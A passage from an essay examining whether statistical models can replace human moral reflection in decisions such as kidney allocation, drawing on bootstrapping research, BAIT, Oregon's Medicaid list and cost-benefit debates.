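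Moral dumbfounding is weaker evidence. In the best-known case, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues asked people about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret and apparently without harm. Many people insisted that this was wrong but could not find a reason that fitted the story. Until recently, as McHugh notes, the evidence consisted of a single study of 30 people that had never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) found that 20% of a student sample and 16% of an online sample admitted to having no reason. Including people who only declared that the act was wrong raised the rates to 32% and 24%.

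*The curious tale of Julie and Mark* reports that participants tended not to believe that the siblings' actions were harmless. If so, they had a reason for their judgements, even though the experimenter had stipulated that no harm was done. After accounting for these beliefs, the researchers estimated the rate of dumbfounding at about zero. Even a high rate wouldn't show that the judgements were mistaken, since people can defend a sound judgement badly, as in Kulveit's example.

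Choice-blindness experiments suggest people can also give reasons too easily. In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a paper survey of moral opinions. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements each person had already rated, so someone who had opposed a principle now appeared to have supported it. When the researchers asked participants to explain their answers, 69% missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. In a similar experiment by the same group during a Swedish election campaign, voters noticed only 22% of the altered answers.

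Some participants may have assumed they had misread the statement the first time and politely defended what was on the form. Even so, a person's explanation of her moral view appears to be poor evidence of how she reached it.

These findings also cast doubt on the models, because modellers fit them to answers from the same kinds of people. Randomising the order of a survey's questions stops order from favouring one patient, but it doesn't remove the effect. If 80% of people choose B when they read B's file first and 60% when they read it second, the model will predict that 70% choose B, and there is no reason to think that figure is correct. Wording is harder to balance by randomising, because the hospital's form has to describe years of life as either gained or lost. A model trained on one wording will apply that wording's effect consistently to every patient.

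### Verdicts with no outcome to check

Goldberg needed the diagnoses to show that the models were better, but he proposed bootstrapping for situations where no such information exists, assuming that what held for psychiatric diagnosis would hold there too. Dawes agreed, and thought a points system for choosing students was fairer than an interview. But both were discussing predictions of things that would eventually happen or that someone could in principle observe, whereas the outcome of a transplant doesn't show who should have received the kidney.

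Part of Goldberg's argument for bootstrapping still holds despite this objection, because it doesn't depend on knowing outcomes. If a surgeon chooses B on Monday and A on Tuesday from the same two files, and she doesn't regard the patients as equally deserving, she was wrong on one of those days, even if nobody knows which. Repeated questions like those of Boerstler and colleagues can therefore measure the noise in her judgments.

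A hospital can calculate Rₛ from the surgeon's choices and the files, but it needs the correct answers to calculate G, Rₑ and C. Without those answers, it can measure how often the surgeon departs from her model but not whether her departures tend to be right. Asking her the same questions again helps a little, because a departure that she makes every time is not random. It could still be either an insight about patients who refused earlier offers or a prejudice.

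Steady prejudice is a problem for bootstrapping even when outcomes exist. Goldberg quotes Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser's warning that a model will reproduce any misconception the judges share. Suppose the surgeon unknowingly takes 1.5 points off patients with B's accent. To her, B's score is then 16.5 and A's is 17, and B gets the kidney 38% of the time only because her judgments are inconsistent. A model that has learned the deduction never gives B the kidney.

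In some moral decisions, the missing standard does little harm. Dawes describes a dispute in Denver in the 1970s about whether the police should adopt a new kind of bullet. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should accomplish, and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on those aims. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight the aims, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. The winning bullet was better at stopping an attacker than the one in use and less likely to cause injury, and everyone involved accepted it. Because it was better than the old bullet on both aims, its superiority didn't depend on the weights. But for eight of the bullets, no other bullet was better on one aim without being worse on the other. Choosing among those eight required a trade-off, and Denver's satisfaction with the result can't show that equal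 weights were the right ones.

Doctors can check one part of the kidney decision, the forecast of years of life gained, against how long patients live. If a statistical model makes better forecasts than the surgeon, the clinical studies are a good reason to use it for that part of the decision. The studies are not evidence about how much a year of life should count against a year of waiting.

### When replacement pays

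Suppose there is a correct answer about each kidney. We can then use the logit formula to compare the errors caused by noise with the errors caused by leaving something out.

In the first case, the model is right that B leads by one point. The surgeon weighs the patients correctly on average, but random influences lead her to pick B only 73% of the time. In the second case, the model still gives B a one-point lead, but A is better by half a point because of a consideration missing from the model. A surgeon who takes it into account picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or 62%.

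| | Surgeon chooses correctly | Model chooses correctly |
|---|---|---|
| B better by 1, as the model implies | 73% | 100% |
| A better by 0.5, because of a missing consideration | 62% | 0% |

Let *p* be the proportion of kidneys for which something is missing in this way. Replacing the surgeon prevents an error in 27% of the ordinary cases and causes one in 62% of the others, so the model makes more correct choices if

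0.27 × (1 − p) > 0.62 × p

This holds when *p* is below about 30%, so a model can leave out a decisive factor in a quarter of all cases and still be right more often than a careful surgeon whose judgments are noisy.

Counting errors treats them as equally bad. If we instead weight each error by the better patient's lead in points, an ordinary error counts as 1 and an omission as 0.5. The model then does better as long as *p* is below about 46%. But omissions can be much larger than half a point. If the missing consideration makes A better by 3 points, the surgeon picks A 95% of the time, and the model does better only if *p* is below about 9%. In general, replacing the person's verdicts with the model's is better when the expected harm from the errors it prevents is greater than the expected harm from the errors it introduces.

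The surgeon also has to notice what is missing from the form. If she never does, she chooses between A and B as though B led by one point, and is right 27% of the time by luck. The model then makes more correct choices than she does whenever it is right about more than half of the kidneys. The reason to keep her is that she can notice things that aren't on the form, so a hospital that makes her decide from the form alone loses most of the benefit.

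Noise is a reason to consult more people as well as a reason to consult a model. If eleven surgeons vote, all of them notice any missing consideration, and their lapses are independent, the majority is right about 95% of the time in the ordinary cases and 80% of the time in the others. Counting all errors equally, the model does better than this panel only if *p* is below about 6%. Real surgeons share training and prejudices, so the benefit of a panel would be smaller, but Goldberg's averages suggest that some of it would remain.

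Dawes gives a good reason to be careful about what counts as a missing consideration. Admitting a student with a low score because of a special talent means rejecting a student with a higher score, who might have had an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. Similarly, a surgeon who discovers something touching about A may not have asked B the same questions, in which case her 62% would measure favouritism.

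The hospital can't look up *p*, but it could have a committee spend a day on each of a hundred past cases, then check how often the surgeon and the model each agreed with the committee. This would be a sensible test, and the model might pass it. But the test would use the committee's careful reflection as the standard for a correct verdict, so a hospital that replaced its surgeons because of the results would be relying on reflection to justify doing so.

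### Letting the public vote

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues argue that a machine can make ethical decisions without agreed moral principles if it combines people's opinions. Their example is a self-driving car that can't avoid hitting somebody. Their data included about 18 million choices by 1.3 million people on the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose between two such accidents.

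In this method, researchers collect choices between pairs of options, fit a set of weights to each voter, and average the weights into a single summary model. When a new dilemma arises, the system uses the summary to work out how the voters would rank the options and then applies a voting rule. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, for the kind of model they use, a large family of voting rules all pick the option with the highest score under the averaged weights. A car using this system therefore applies an additive rule derived from the choices of more than a million voters.

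A defender can say that elections don't need a standard of correctness either, since the winner has the right to govern even if a losing candidate was better. This is a respectable argument, but unlike the argument from bootstrapping, it appeals to the authority of a fair procedure instead of the accuracy of the result. People can then reasonably ask whether the procedure was fair. The Moral Machine's voters were the people who chose to visit the site. They answered without hearing arguments from one another, and they could not propose an option that the site hadn't offered.

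Rachel Freedman and colleagues used people's choices more narrowly in a 2018 study of kidney exchange, in which patients who have willing but incompatible donors swap them. Their algorithm first found the largest possible number of transplants, then used weights from a public survey only to choose between sets of swaps of the same size. Existing programs already have to break such ties, perhaps by an accident of how their code was written, so the model replaces very little reflection here. Putting the number of transplants first is a larger moral decision, which didn't come from the survey.

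### Modelling what people would judge if they knew more

In *Moral AI* (2024), Jana Schaich Borg, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Vincent Conitzer propose correcting people's judgements before relying on them. Like the others, their method first asks people which features of a patient should count and fits models to their choices between patients. It then tries to estimate what people would have chosen without ignorance, confusion or bias, and combines the corrected models for a group. They call the result artificial improved democracy. A hospital could compare its verdict with a doctor's decision, so that she would think again if the two differed.

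Plain bootstrapping would preserve the surgeon's deduction for B's accent. If she says that accents shouldn't count but her choices show that they do, the modeller can improve on plain bootstrapping by removing the deduction, which puts B ahead again. She would have little reason to object, because the correction follows her own principle. Corrections of this kind would probably have wide support, since almost everyone Keswani and colleagues interviewed ruled out features such as race.

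Other corrections would be harder to justify. Suppose a surgeon says that dependants shouldn't count, yet keeps choosing patients who have them. Her choices may reveal a bias towards parents, or her stated principle may be too simple. The model gives the kidney to A if the modeller removes the weight on dependants, and to B otherwise. The modeller can't call her choices biased without deciding that her principle is the better guide. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results are a reason to distrust principles too.

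Ignorance is easier to test than bias. Researchers can explain what five years of dialysis does to a patient, ask the same people again and see which choices change. They can't do this for every fact that might matter, so a model has to extrapolate to what better-informed people would say. Where people have already learned a fact, researchers can check the extrapolation against their later choices. They can't check a model of a person free of all bias this way, because they have no unbiased person to observe. Two modellers who disagreed about whether concern for dependants is a bias would also model that person differently.

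## What a verdict without reflection leaves out

Suppose the hospital's kidney rule includes every relevant consideration, gives each the correct weight, and selects B, who ought to get the kidney. B gets it, but nobody at the hospital has thought about why. Anyone who thinks something has still gone wrong needs an objection that doesn't depend on the rule making mistakes.

### Knowing that and knowing why

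One complaint is that the surgeon doesn't understand what she is doing. Alison Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, distinguishes knowing that something is right from understanding why it is, and treats understanding as a set of abilities. A surgeon who understands why B should get the kidney can follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. She can work out who should get the kidney from the facts about the patients and, if told the answer, pick out the facts that make it right. She can also do this for similar but not identical cases. Reading two scores off a screen gives her none of these abilities. If B turned out to have declined a kidney last year, she would have to wait for a new score to know whether B should still get this one.

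Hills values moral understanding partly because it helps people judge new cases. She also thinks an action has moral worth only if someone does the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Immanuel Kant's shopkeeper gives customers the correct change out of self-interest, so his action is right but has no moral worth. Hills adds a shopkeeper who means well but gives the correct change only because someone told him it was right. She thinks his action lacks moral worth too. A surgeon who simply follows the score is in much the same position.

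Yet people often do well to take moral advice. Hills discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but often misses it unless it is blatant. Jones thinks that when women he knows call a man sexist, Peter should believe them even if he can't see why. Sreenivasan (2023) denies that it reflects badly on you to accept advice from someone who knows what you should do when you don't. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that relying on such advice is often less than ideal, but argues that this makes it neither bad nor worse than ignoring reliable advice. Hills herself accepts that people with poor moral judgement may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do.

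These replies seem right about the kidney case. B has far more at stake than the surgeon. A hospital would be indulging its surgeon if it risked giving the kidney to the wrong patient so that she could act with moral worth.

Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding is more than knowledge. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Paulina Sliwa argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list of abilities can't account for the importance of first-hand experience. A surgeon who has been on dialysis may have a better grasp of why waiting counts than a colleague who explains it more fluently. On either account, a surgeon who could find the right answer only by looking at the screen would seem to understand very little.

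When a surgeon defers to a model, perhaps nobody understands what makes its verdict right. Peter's case also differs in this respect, because the women who advise him can see what makes the man's conduct sexist, even if they can't get Peter to see it.

### A model of what colleagues would do

Behavioural Artificial Intelligence Technology, or BAIT, is a Dutch system that fits a choice model to experts' decisions. In *BAIT* (2021), ten Broeke, Hulscher and colleagues applied it to decisions about necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease that mainly affects very premature babies. Some babies with the disease will die without an operation, but up to half of those who have one die around the time of surgery, and most survivors have long-term problems. Doctors have to recommend either surgery or comfort care, which aims to relieve suffering.

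Two surgeons and two specialists in newborn care chose 14 factors, including birth weight, brain scans and the parents' wishes. Fifteen experts then said whether they would recommend surgery in 35 invented cases, and the researchers used their answers to weight the factors. For a new baby, BAIT estimates what percentage of such experts would recommend surgery, and uses colours to show which factors raised or lowered the figure. Three of the five researchers have ties to Councyl, the company that sells the system.

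In the fitted model, a baby whose parents want surgery scores 2.154 higher than one whose parents want comfort care. Suppose that 18% of experts would recommend surgery for a baby whose parents want comfort care. In the logit formula, 18% corresponds to a score of about −1.52. If the parents wanted surgery instead, the score would be about 0.64, and the prediction would be

1 / (1 + e^−0.64) = 65%

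The parents' wishes can turn a small minority of doctors into a clear majority, but the weight the model gives those wishes doesn't show why. Doctors may think that parents have a right to decide, or that a child does better with parents who wanted the operation. These reasons can lead to different recommendations when the mother and father disagree or have misunderstood the odds.

Caspar Chorus, a co-founder of Councyl, says in TU Delft's *Smart software assistant knows what your colleagues would do* that the method predicts what percentage of colleagues would make a certain decision "and why". That is true if "why" means which factors moved the percentage. In *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026) used BAIT to model when 36 intensive care doctors in Amsterdam would withdraw life support. They acknowledge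 that BAIT can't explain why the doctors considered a criterion relevant. Age had one of the largest effects. A doctor may count age because older patients recover less well, or because they have already had long lives. Both reasons could produce the same weight, though many people would accept the first and object to the second.

A hospital can partly fill this gap by writing its reasons next to its weights. Suppose the committee recorded that it gave 1.5 points for each dependant because a dependant would lose someone's care. A surgeon could then disagree with that reason, or apply it to a patient who looks after a neighbour. She would be following something more like an adviser's letter, though somebody had to reflect to write it.

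### What the other patient loses

In *The Costs of Tragedy* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum distinguishes the obvious question about a hard choice, which is what to do, from the tragic question, which is whether any option is free of serious wrongdoing. Cost-benefit analysis, which adds up the gains and losses of each option, can help with the obvious question, but Nussbaum argues that it tends to obscure the tragic one. Philosophers use the term "moral remainder" for whatever a person still has to regret or make up for after choosing correctly.

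A hospital that fairly chooses B over A for a kidney often does A no wrong, though A is unlucky and the hospital should be sorry. Suppose instead that a doctor had promised A the next kidney. Giving it to B might still be right, but the hospital would have broken its word, and it would owe A an apology and whatever help it could offer. A rule that gave A points for the promise would reduce B's lead, but the result wouldn't show that the hospital owed A anything.

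Nussbaum thinks the tragic question is worth asking even when it doesn't change the decision, because it can lead people to prevent such choices from arising. In one of her examples, academics had to choose between attending a late-afternoon talk and collecting their children. Each could agonise over which duty came first, but the department could also move the talks. A hospital that keeps having to choose between patients like A and B might similarly ask why it has so few kidneys.

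A defender of the model can reply that models are good at keeping track of sacrifices. BAIT's colours already show which factors counted against a verdict, and the hospital's software could print beside B's name that A would have gained five more years. A model can even partly answer the tragic question. If the hospital built in the strict theory that forbids violating any right, its software could flag any case where every option violates one, and a senior doctor could look at it.

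A model can report that A is owed an apology only if somebody has already specified which acts are wrongs. Otherwise it scores five lost years and a broken promise both as points, though only the promise calls for an apology. Somebody also has to read the report and speak to A. But the surgeon can apologise to A without reconsidering who should get the kidney, so a moral remainder such as this owed apology is not much of a reason to reopen the verdict.

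### Who can argue with the weights

Even a correct rule may lack legitimacy, the right to settle a matter for people who disagree. In Jürgen Habermas's ideal discussion of a moral question, everyone affected takes part freely and equally, nobody deceives anyone, and only the better argument sways them. A patient who receives a score has not taken part in any such discussion.

Formal models can make the ideal harder to reach. Someone who can't follow the notation will struggle to challenge the rule, however good her objection is. Michel Foucault held that power is present wherever one person tries to direct another's behaviour, and people who write moral rules into software direct the behaviour of everyone it affects. A car maker can use one update to change how a million cars treat pedestrians before the public has discussed what the cars should do, and it can keep the code secret. The company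 has this power because it is good at making and selling cars, which is no evidence that its moral views are sound.

The objection is weaker where people already nearly agree, since software that carries out their agreement takes little away from them. It is also weaker where a model only gives people something to discuss. Neither is true of the kidney rule, because people disagree about dependants and the rule determines the decision.

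However, published weights may be easier to challenge than a committee's intuitions. A patient without children can read that a dependant counts for 1.5 and complain to a newspaper without knowing any mathematics. It would be much harder for her to show that a committee had favoured parents. Such models can also bring differences between experts to light. In *Do Treatment Choices by Artificial Intelligence Correspond to Reality?*, Verhoeven, Mulia and colleagues (2025) went back to the answers behind BAIT's model for sick babies. They found that experts at a hospital in Groningen had recommended surgery 53% of the time, against 62% for experts elsewhere in the Netherlands, a difference that parents in Groningen could reasonably want to know about.

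Open discussion has its own inequalities. Jaggar and Tobin argue that discourse ethics, which includes Habermas's ideal, lends itself to rationalising the moral claims of people with more social power. At a public meeting about allocating kidneys, a retired judge will probably get a better hearing than a cleaner who speaks little Dutch, while a points system gives them the same credit for the same wait.

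Publishing a model helps only if people can interpret it. *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour 2024) discusses the view of Babic and colleagues that when AI allocates scarce resources, people may reasonably accept some loss of accuracy for a model they can interpret, to make the procedure fair. Fazelpour warns against assuming that an interpretable model must be less accurate, because several models often predict about equally well and some of them may be easy to interpret. He also argues that a less accurate model need not lead to less accurate decisions. For example, surgeons who can see how a simple model produced its verdict may catch mistakes they would miss in a complicated one.

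If the hospital publishes the weight of 1.5 but ignores every complaint, patients can see how they are being treated but can't change it. Publication makes the rule legitimate only if the hospital also hears objections and answers them, which requires reflecting on the weights.

### Losing practice

Relying on a model could also do harm slowly, over years, even if each verdict looks acceptable. In *The Possibility of Normative Moral Decision Making Artificial Intelligence*, a master's dissertation that takes BAIT as its main case, Vierhout (2024) argues that doctors who treat the system as an authority will stop their own practice from developing. A model fitted to past decisions can only extend them to new cases. Vierhout thinks many moral insights come from the rare occasions when someone facing a particular patient goes against what she had thought she should do, with unexpected results.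 Doctors who always follow the model will have fewer such occasions to learn from.

Doctors may defer to the model even when they doubt it. Vierhout points out that a doctor may have to justify her decision to grieving parents or to a court. She can easily cite a percentage, but she may struggle to explain her sense that this family could cope. Vierhout expects doctors to give less weight to empathy and to their reading of people, and worries that a generation who always had such tools might never develop these skills. Hills's account gives this worry some support, since people who need practice to gain an ability may not gain it if a machine does the work.

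Vierhout's case is philosophical and includes no measurements, but Verhoeven and colleagues compared BAIT's advice with 40 real decisions about babies in Groningen, half for surgery and half for comfort care. A version fitted to 17 local experts matched 85% of the decisions, and one fitted to 62 experts from across the country matched 80%. These figures probably overstate BAIT's accuracy, because the researchers used the same 40 babies to choose the percentage at which a prediction counted as advice to operate. Nine decisions differed from the advice of at least one version. In six of the nine, the doctors did what the parents wanted, and following the version that disagreed would have meant recommending the opposite.

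That doesn't show the doctors were right. Four babies had surgery even though at least one version pointed to comfort care. Three of them died, and the fourth had normal cognitive development at age two. Even with these outcomes, it is hard to say which of the four operations should have gone ahead.

Neither this study nor the one in Amsterdam tested whether doctors decide differently after seeing the percentage. Thoral and colleagues think BAIT may unintentionally reinforce majority opinions, and cite a study of doctors' professional networks that suggests colleagues have at least a modest influence on end-of-life care. In a 2023 experiment on a different kind of advice, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues showed people ChatGPT's answers to trolley problems. The advice was inconsistent, but it shifted people's judgements even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its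 influence. Doctors who know their field may be harder to sway than members of the public facing an unfamiliar puzzle.

To keep the system current, ten Broeke and colleagues suggest updating it with each new real decision. This could make the problem worse if the system has influenced those decisions. Suppose that 70 of 100 surgeons would give the kidney to B, and the hospital shows this figure to all of them. A third of the 30 dissenters come to share the majority's view, so the updated model shows 80%. If a third of the remaining dissenters change their minds after each update, the next two figures are 87% and 91%, although nobody has offered a new argument for B.

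The hospital can avoid most of this by asking surgeons to record their choices before they see the model's prediction, and fitting the model only to those first choices. A model could then help surgeons improve their judgement. Vierhout suggests that experts who discovered skin colour had influenced their decisions would probably change how they decided, and that students could use BAIT to learn how experienced doctors weigh a case.

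### Routine decisions and policies

How much a hospital loses by not reflecting depends on the decision. Vierhout contrasts the sick babies with patients who have torn a meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee. If a model wrongly advises against surgery, the patient may be in discomfort for longer, but the moral stakes are fairly low. An orthopaedic surgeon also sees so many of these injuries that she can leave some decisions to software and still get plenty of practice. The Groningen hospital has only 10 to 20 babies a year with bowel disease severe enough for doctors to consider surgery, so they lose a noticeable share of their experience with each decision they leave to a model. Because these cases are so rare, doctors also have good reason to want their colleagues' opinions, provided they form their own first.

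Routine decisions can also add up to a policy. Whether one 80-year-old has a knee operation is mostly a matter for her and her surgeon, but a rule of advising against surgery for everyone over 80 determines how the hospital treats old people. Similarly, the 1.5 points for each dependant decide between A and B on a single night, but over ten years they direct more kidneys to people with dependants and fewer to people without. The people who set that figure owe patients a reason for it and a chance to object. The surgeon on duty can usually apply it, provided she watches for cases like patient C's.

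## Revising the model against human judgement

A surgeon who watches for patients like C will eventually find one, and the hospital will then have to change either its rule or its mind. A committee can also go looking for such cases before the rule decides about anybody. It works in a cycle:

1. Write down the considerations, the weights and the way of combining them.
2. Collect some cases, including past patients and invented ones at the extremes. Each member records who should get the kidney before seeing any scores.
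3. Score the cases.
4. List the cases where the scores clash with the members' considered judgements.
5. Work out which part of the model caused each clash.
6. Change that part, or give up the judgement.
7. Score all the cases again, because a change that fixes one may upset another.

This is the method of reflective equilibrium, with a points system in place of the principles.

### Finding the faulty part

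The fifth step is the hardest. The kidney rule puts patient C first because C has eleven dependants, although C would gain only one year of life. If the committee disagrees with this ranking, the file may be wrong, since some of the eleven could be adults who support themselves. The model may also omit a consideration, give one the wrong weight or combine them badly. Or the committee may be prejudiced against large families.

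Suppose the file is right. The committee first tries lowering the weight on dependants from 1.5 to 1. C drops from 18.5 points to 13, behind A and B, who tie at 17. But a patient like C but with sixteen dependants would score 18 and come first. No positive weight can solve the problem, because the rule counts the eleventh dependant as much as the first, so enough dependants will always outweigh everything else.

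The committee therefore goes back to 1.5 and counts no more than two dependants. C now scores 5, while A and B keep their 17 and 18. When the members score all the cases again, they find that a parent of three ties with a parent of two who is otherwise identical, and some of them think the third child should count for something. So they try giving each further dependant half as many points as the one before. However many dependants a patient has, the total stays below 3:

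1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 3

The revised model now fits every judgement on the committee's list. C still scores about 5, a third child adds a little to the score, and B scores 17.25 to A's 17.

Then somebody asks why a second child should count half as much as a first. The answer depends on what the points are for, which the members did not settle when they agreed on the number. If the points stand for what a child loses when a parent dies, the second child loses as much as the first, and so does the eleventh. The committee would then have to restore the original rule and accept C in first place, or find some other reason for putting C lower. If the points recognise that a patient has a parent's responsibilities, one child may be enough, and A gets the kidney if the committee counts only whether a patient has dependants.

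In real institutions, clashes can arise in many more places. In *The ethical canary*, Charlton and DiStefano discuss bodies that decide which treatments a health service will pay for. They sort such a body's moral commitments into values such as justice, principles that guide action, standards that specify how to do things, and judgements about particular cases. Two parts of the written policy may conflict, or two decisions may. Staff may also fail to follow the policy, or follow a better practice that it doesn't include. In the kidney case, the committee began by adjusting a standard, 1.5 points per dependant, and ended up doubting the principle behind it.

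### Models that are good enough for the problem

Lawrence Phillips, a decision analyst at the London School of Economics, has used a similar cycle with companies and public bodies for decades. In *A theory of requisite decision models* (1984), he called a model requisite if its form and content are sufficient to solve a particular problem. The people who own the problem build the model with an analyst. Whenever the results make them uneasy, they look for the cause and develop the model further. They treat it as requisite once no new intuitions arise. *Decision Conferencing* (Phillips, 2007) describes meetings that typically take two days, in which a facilitator guides the discussion but doesn't contribute to its content. Participants change their intuitions as well as the model.

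Phillips (2025), in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, describes a British manufacturer whose best-selling product had nearly killed a user. The product brought in 70% of the company's revenue, and over 11 months the board had repeatedly refused to change its design. Phillips built a decision tree, a diagram of the choices and the uncertain events that might follow each one. When he showed it to the managing director, the director remembered that an earlier product launch had gone badly, so they added that possibility to the branch for the new design. At the next board meeting, members disputed several of the probabilities and financial values, and tried their own figures on a computer. The old design came out ahead only if they made three particular changes together, and no member believed all three. The board approved the new design at that meeting without having agreed on the figures.

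The director got a decision, but the tree Phillips describes covered technology, sales and profit, with no separate entry for the people the product might injure. If the old design had been more profitable, the same tree could have settled the board's doubts while leaving out the main moral reason for a change. A model can be sufficient for the people who own a problem but not for those who bear the consequences. Phillips (1984) recommends including people with varied views and making good use of the arguments between them, which would help if someone in the room spoke for the users.

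Phillips added a second test after working with Robb Wilmot, then managing director of International Computers Ltd, who had to allocate £200 million to developing alternatives to mainframe computers. A few days after a meeting with his team, Wilmot tried different assumptions in their model. He disliked the result of the first change, went back to the original and tried others, until he suddenly told Phillips to close the computer because he knew what to do. Phillips never learned what Wilmot decided, but he concluded that a model is also requisite when it resolves the decision-maker's unease. He thinks such a model lets people explore possible futures safely, and that they may discard it afterwards. This is a clear example of the tool view, since Wilmot didn't take his answer from the model.

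### Standards and changing aims

The kidney committee set out to correct a number but found that it had to reconsider one of its aims. Richardson (2000), in *The Stupidity of the Cost-Benefit Standard*, argues that intelligent deliberation requires being willing and able to revise one's aims as new information comes in. He calls the cost-benefit standard stupid because it leaves no room for such revision when governments use it as a general standard of public choice. He thinks the word is fair only because a more intelligent way of making political decisions is available, and he sketches one.

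Suppose an analyst surveys the public about how much a dependant should count and enters the average in the kidney rule. If the respondents never discussed what the points were for, the analyst has measured their answers to a question they might have rejected after an hour's conversation. Silverman (2025) makes a related complaint about American practice in *The Biden Administration's Initiative to Modernize Regulatory Review*. The administration tried to answer several criticisms of cost-benefit analysis, but in his view it still treated people's preferences as fixed and formed outside the process.

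Some defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that critics expect it to do a job it was never meant for. The American Prospect's *Choice Cuts* argues that the method informs choices rather than making them, and forces people to state their reasons for what they propose. In *Rethinking Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Matthew Adler and Eric Posner distinguish a moral criterion, such as people's overall well-being, from a procedure that an agency can justifiably use to serve it. An official could then follow the procedure without believing that its totals define what is right. Both replies defend the method by giving it a smaller role than the one Richardson attacks.

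The economist Amartya Sen replies more ambitiously that the method itself can accommodate learning. In *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Sen (2000) calls a value judgement nonbasic if it relies on an assumption about the facts. New knowledge can overturn such a judgement, and so can the results of applying it. People may not grasp what a set of weights implies until they see the ranking it produces. Sen therefore suggests treating the weights as tentative and asking whether they need revising once the results are in. Corrections can go in either direction, because people are sometimes surer of the value of a particular benefit and sometimes surer of their view of the whole outcome. He admits that the usual applications run only from weights to results.

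Sen's version better describes what a sensible committee does, and it answers the charge that a cost-benefit format must be rigid. But people do the rethinking between calculations. A calculation can show that C comes first, but not whether this is a discovery about large families or a defect in the rule. Sen and Richardson are therefore closer than the titles of their articles suggest. Sen's reply offers little support to anyone who wants a model to replace reflection, because it keeps the format by leaving room for reflection.

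Asking for reasons can also undo an agreement. Sen discusses Cass Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorised agreements, in which people agree on a decision partly because they haven't spelled out their grounds for it. The kidney committee had this kind of agreement about 1.5 points until the question about the second child came up. Sen still thinks there is a case for explicit valuation in public decisions, because people outside the process may legitimately want to know why the government chose one option over another. A patient without children would have a strong claim to know the committee's reason, and an even stronger claim to be told if there was none.

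### Oregon's first list

In 1989 Oregon's legislature voted to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to everyone below the poverty line. To afford this, the programme would cover fewer treatments. An 11-member Health Services Commission was to rank treatments by importance, and the legislature would fund the list from the top down until the money ran out.

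The commission's first draft, in May 1990, ranked more than 1,600 pairs of a condition and a treatment by cost-effectiveness. For each pair, it calculated

cost of treatment ÷ (gain in quality of life × years the gain lasts)

and put the lowest results at the top. To measure quality of life, it used a telephone survey in which about a thousand Oregonians rated various symptoms and disabilities. David Hadorn, a physician who wrote about the list in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1991, picked out some of the results.

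| Treatment | Rank | Cost | Gain in quality of life | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a tooth | 371 | $38 | 0.08 | 4 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | 372 | $4,015 | 0.71 | 48 |
| Splints for the jaw joint | 376 | $99 | 0.16 | 5 |
| Removing an inflamed appendix | 377 | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 |

An ectopic pregnancy, which develops outside the womb, and appendicitis can both be fatal if untreated. Yet operating on either cost roughly $120 for each quality-adjusted year of life, about the same as capping teeth, so the commission's list placed the treatments close together, with capped teeth above the operations. Few people could accept that order, and the commission withdrew the list.

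Part of the trouble was that many of the figures for cost and duration were rough estimates. But better figures could only have changed how many tooth caps the formula treated as equal to a life. One appendix operation cost as much as about 150 tooth caps. By the formula, those caps produced 48 quality-adjusted years, slightly more than the 47 from the operation. If a cap had cost twice as much, the state could have bought only 75 for the price of one operation, but if each cap had also lasted twice as long or helped twice as much, the total would still have been 48 years. As with patient C's dependants, enough small benefits can always outweigh a life.

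Hadorn traced the public reaction to what the ethicist Albert Jonsen had called the rule of rescue, the sense that people have a duty to save an identifiable person in immediate danger. A defender of the formula could answer that people should revise this feeling, because the list compared what the state could buy with the same money, not one person's tooth with another person's life, and 150 people with toothache are easy to overlook when none of them is dying. That is a reasonable warning about the feeling, but it doesn't show that relieving their pain is worth as much as saving a life. Many people who understand the arithmetic would still treat the appendix first.

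The commission accepted the judgement and changed how its model combined benefits. It sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked them, drawing on views that Oregonians had expressed at 47 community meetings. Treatments that prevent death from an acute condition and lead to full recovery came first, followed by maternity care. Treatments that make little or no difference came last. Within each category, the commissioners mainly considered how much a treatment helped and gave cost little weight. They then moved items up or down by hand where a position seemed unreasonable. The 1991 list had 709 items, and the legislature agreed to fund the first 587.

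Putting categories before totals is a principled repair because it explains why saving a life comes before capping any number of teeth. The moves by hand are harder to assess. Some probably corrected real mistakes, but a commissioner who moves one treatment without stating a rule has no way to tell whether similar treatments should move too. The community meetings were also an imperfect source of public values, since many of the people who came worked in health care and few were on Medicaid.

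In 1992 the federal government refused to approve Oregon's revised plan because the ranking still drew on the telephone survey, in which people had rated lives with disabilities that most of them didn't have. It believed this conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act. Oregon removed those ratings, won approval in 1993 and started the programme in 1994. The commissioners had noticed at once that treatment for teeth ranked above treatment for appendixes, but the effect on disabled people was harder to see because it was spread across hundreds of small adjustments, none of which made any line of the list look absurd.

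### Points for lungs

The United States now allocates lungs with a points system much like the invented kidney rule. On 9 March 2023 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the country's rules for sharing organs, introduced the lung composite allocation score. The previous rules also used a score, but they first sorted candidates into groups by distance from the donor and by blood type. A very sick candidate just outside a distance boundary could therefore rank below a healthier one just inside it. The new system drops the boundaries and scores every candidate out of 100.

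| Consideration | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 25 |
| Expected survival after the transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Having donated an organ while alive | 5 |
| Blood type | 5 |
| Height | 5 |
| Immune sensitivity | 5 |
| Efficiency of travel | 5 |
| Closeness to the donor | 5 |

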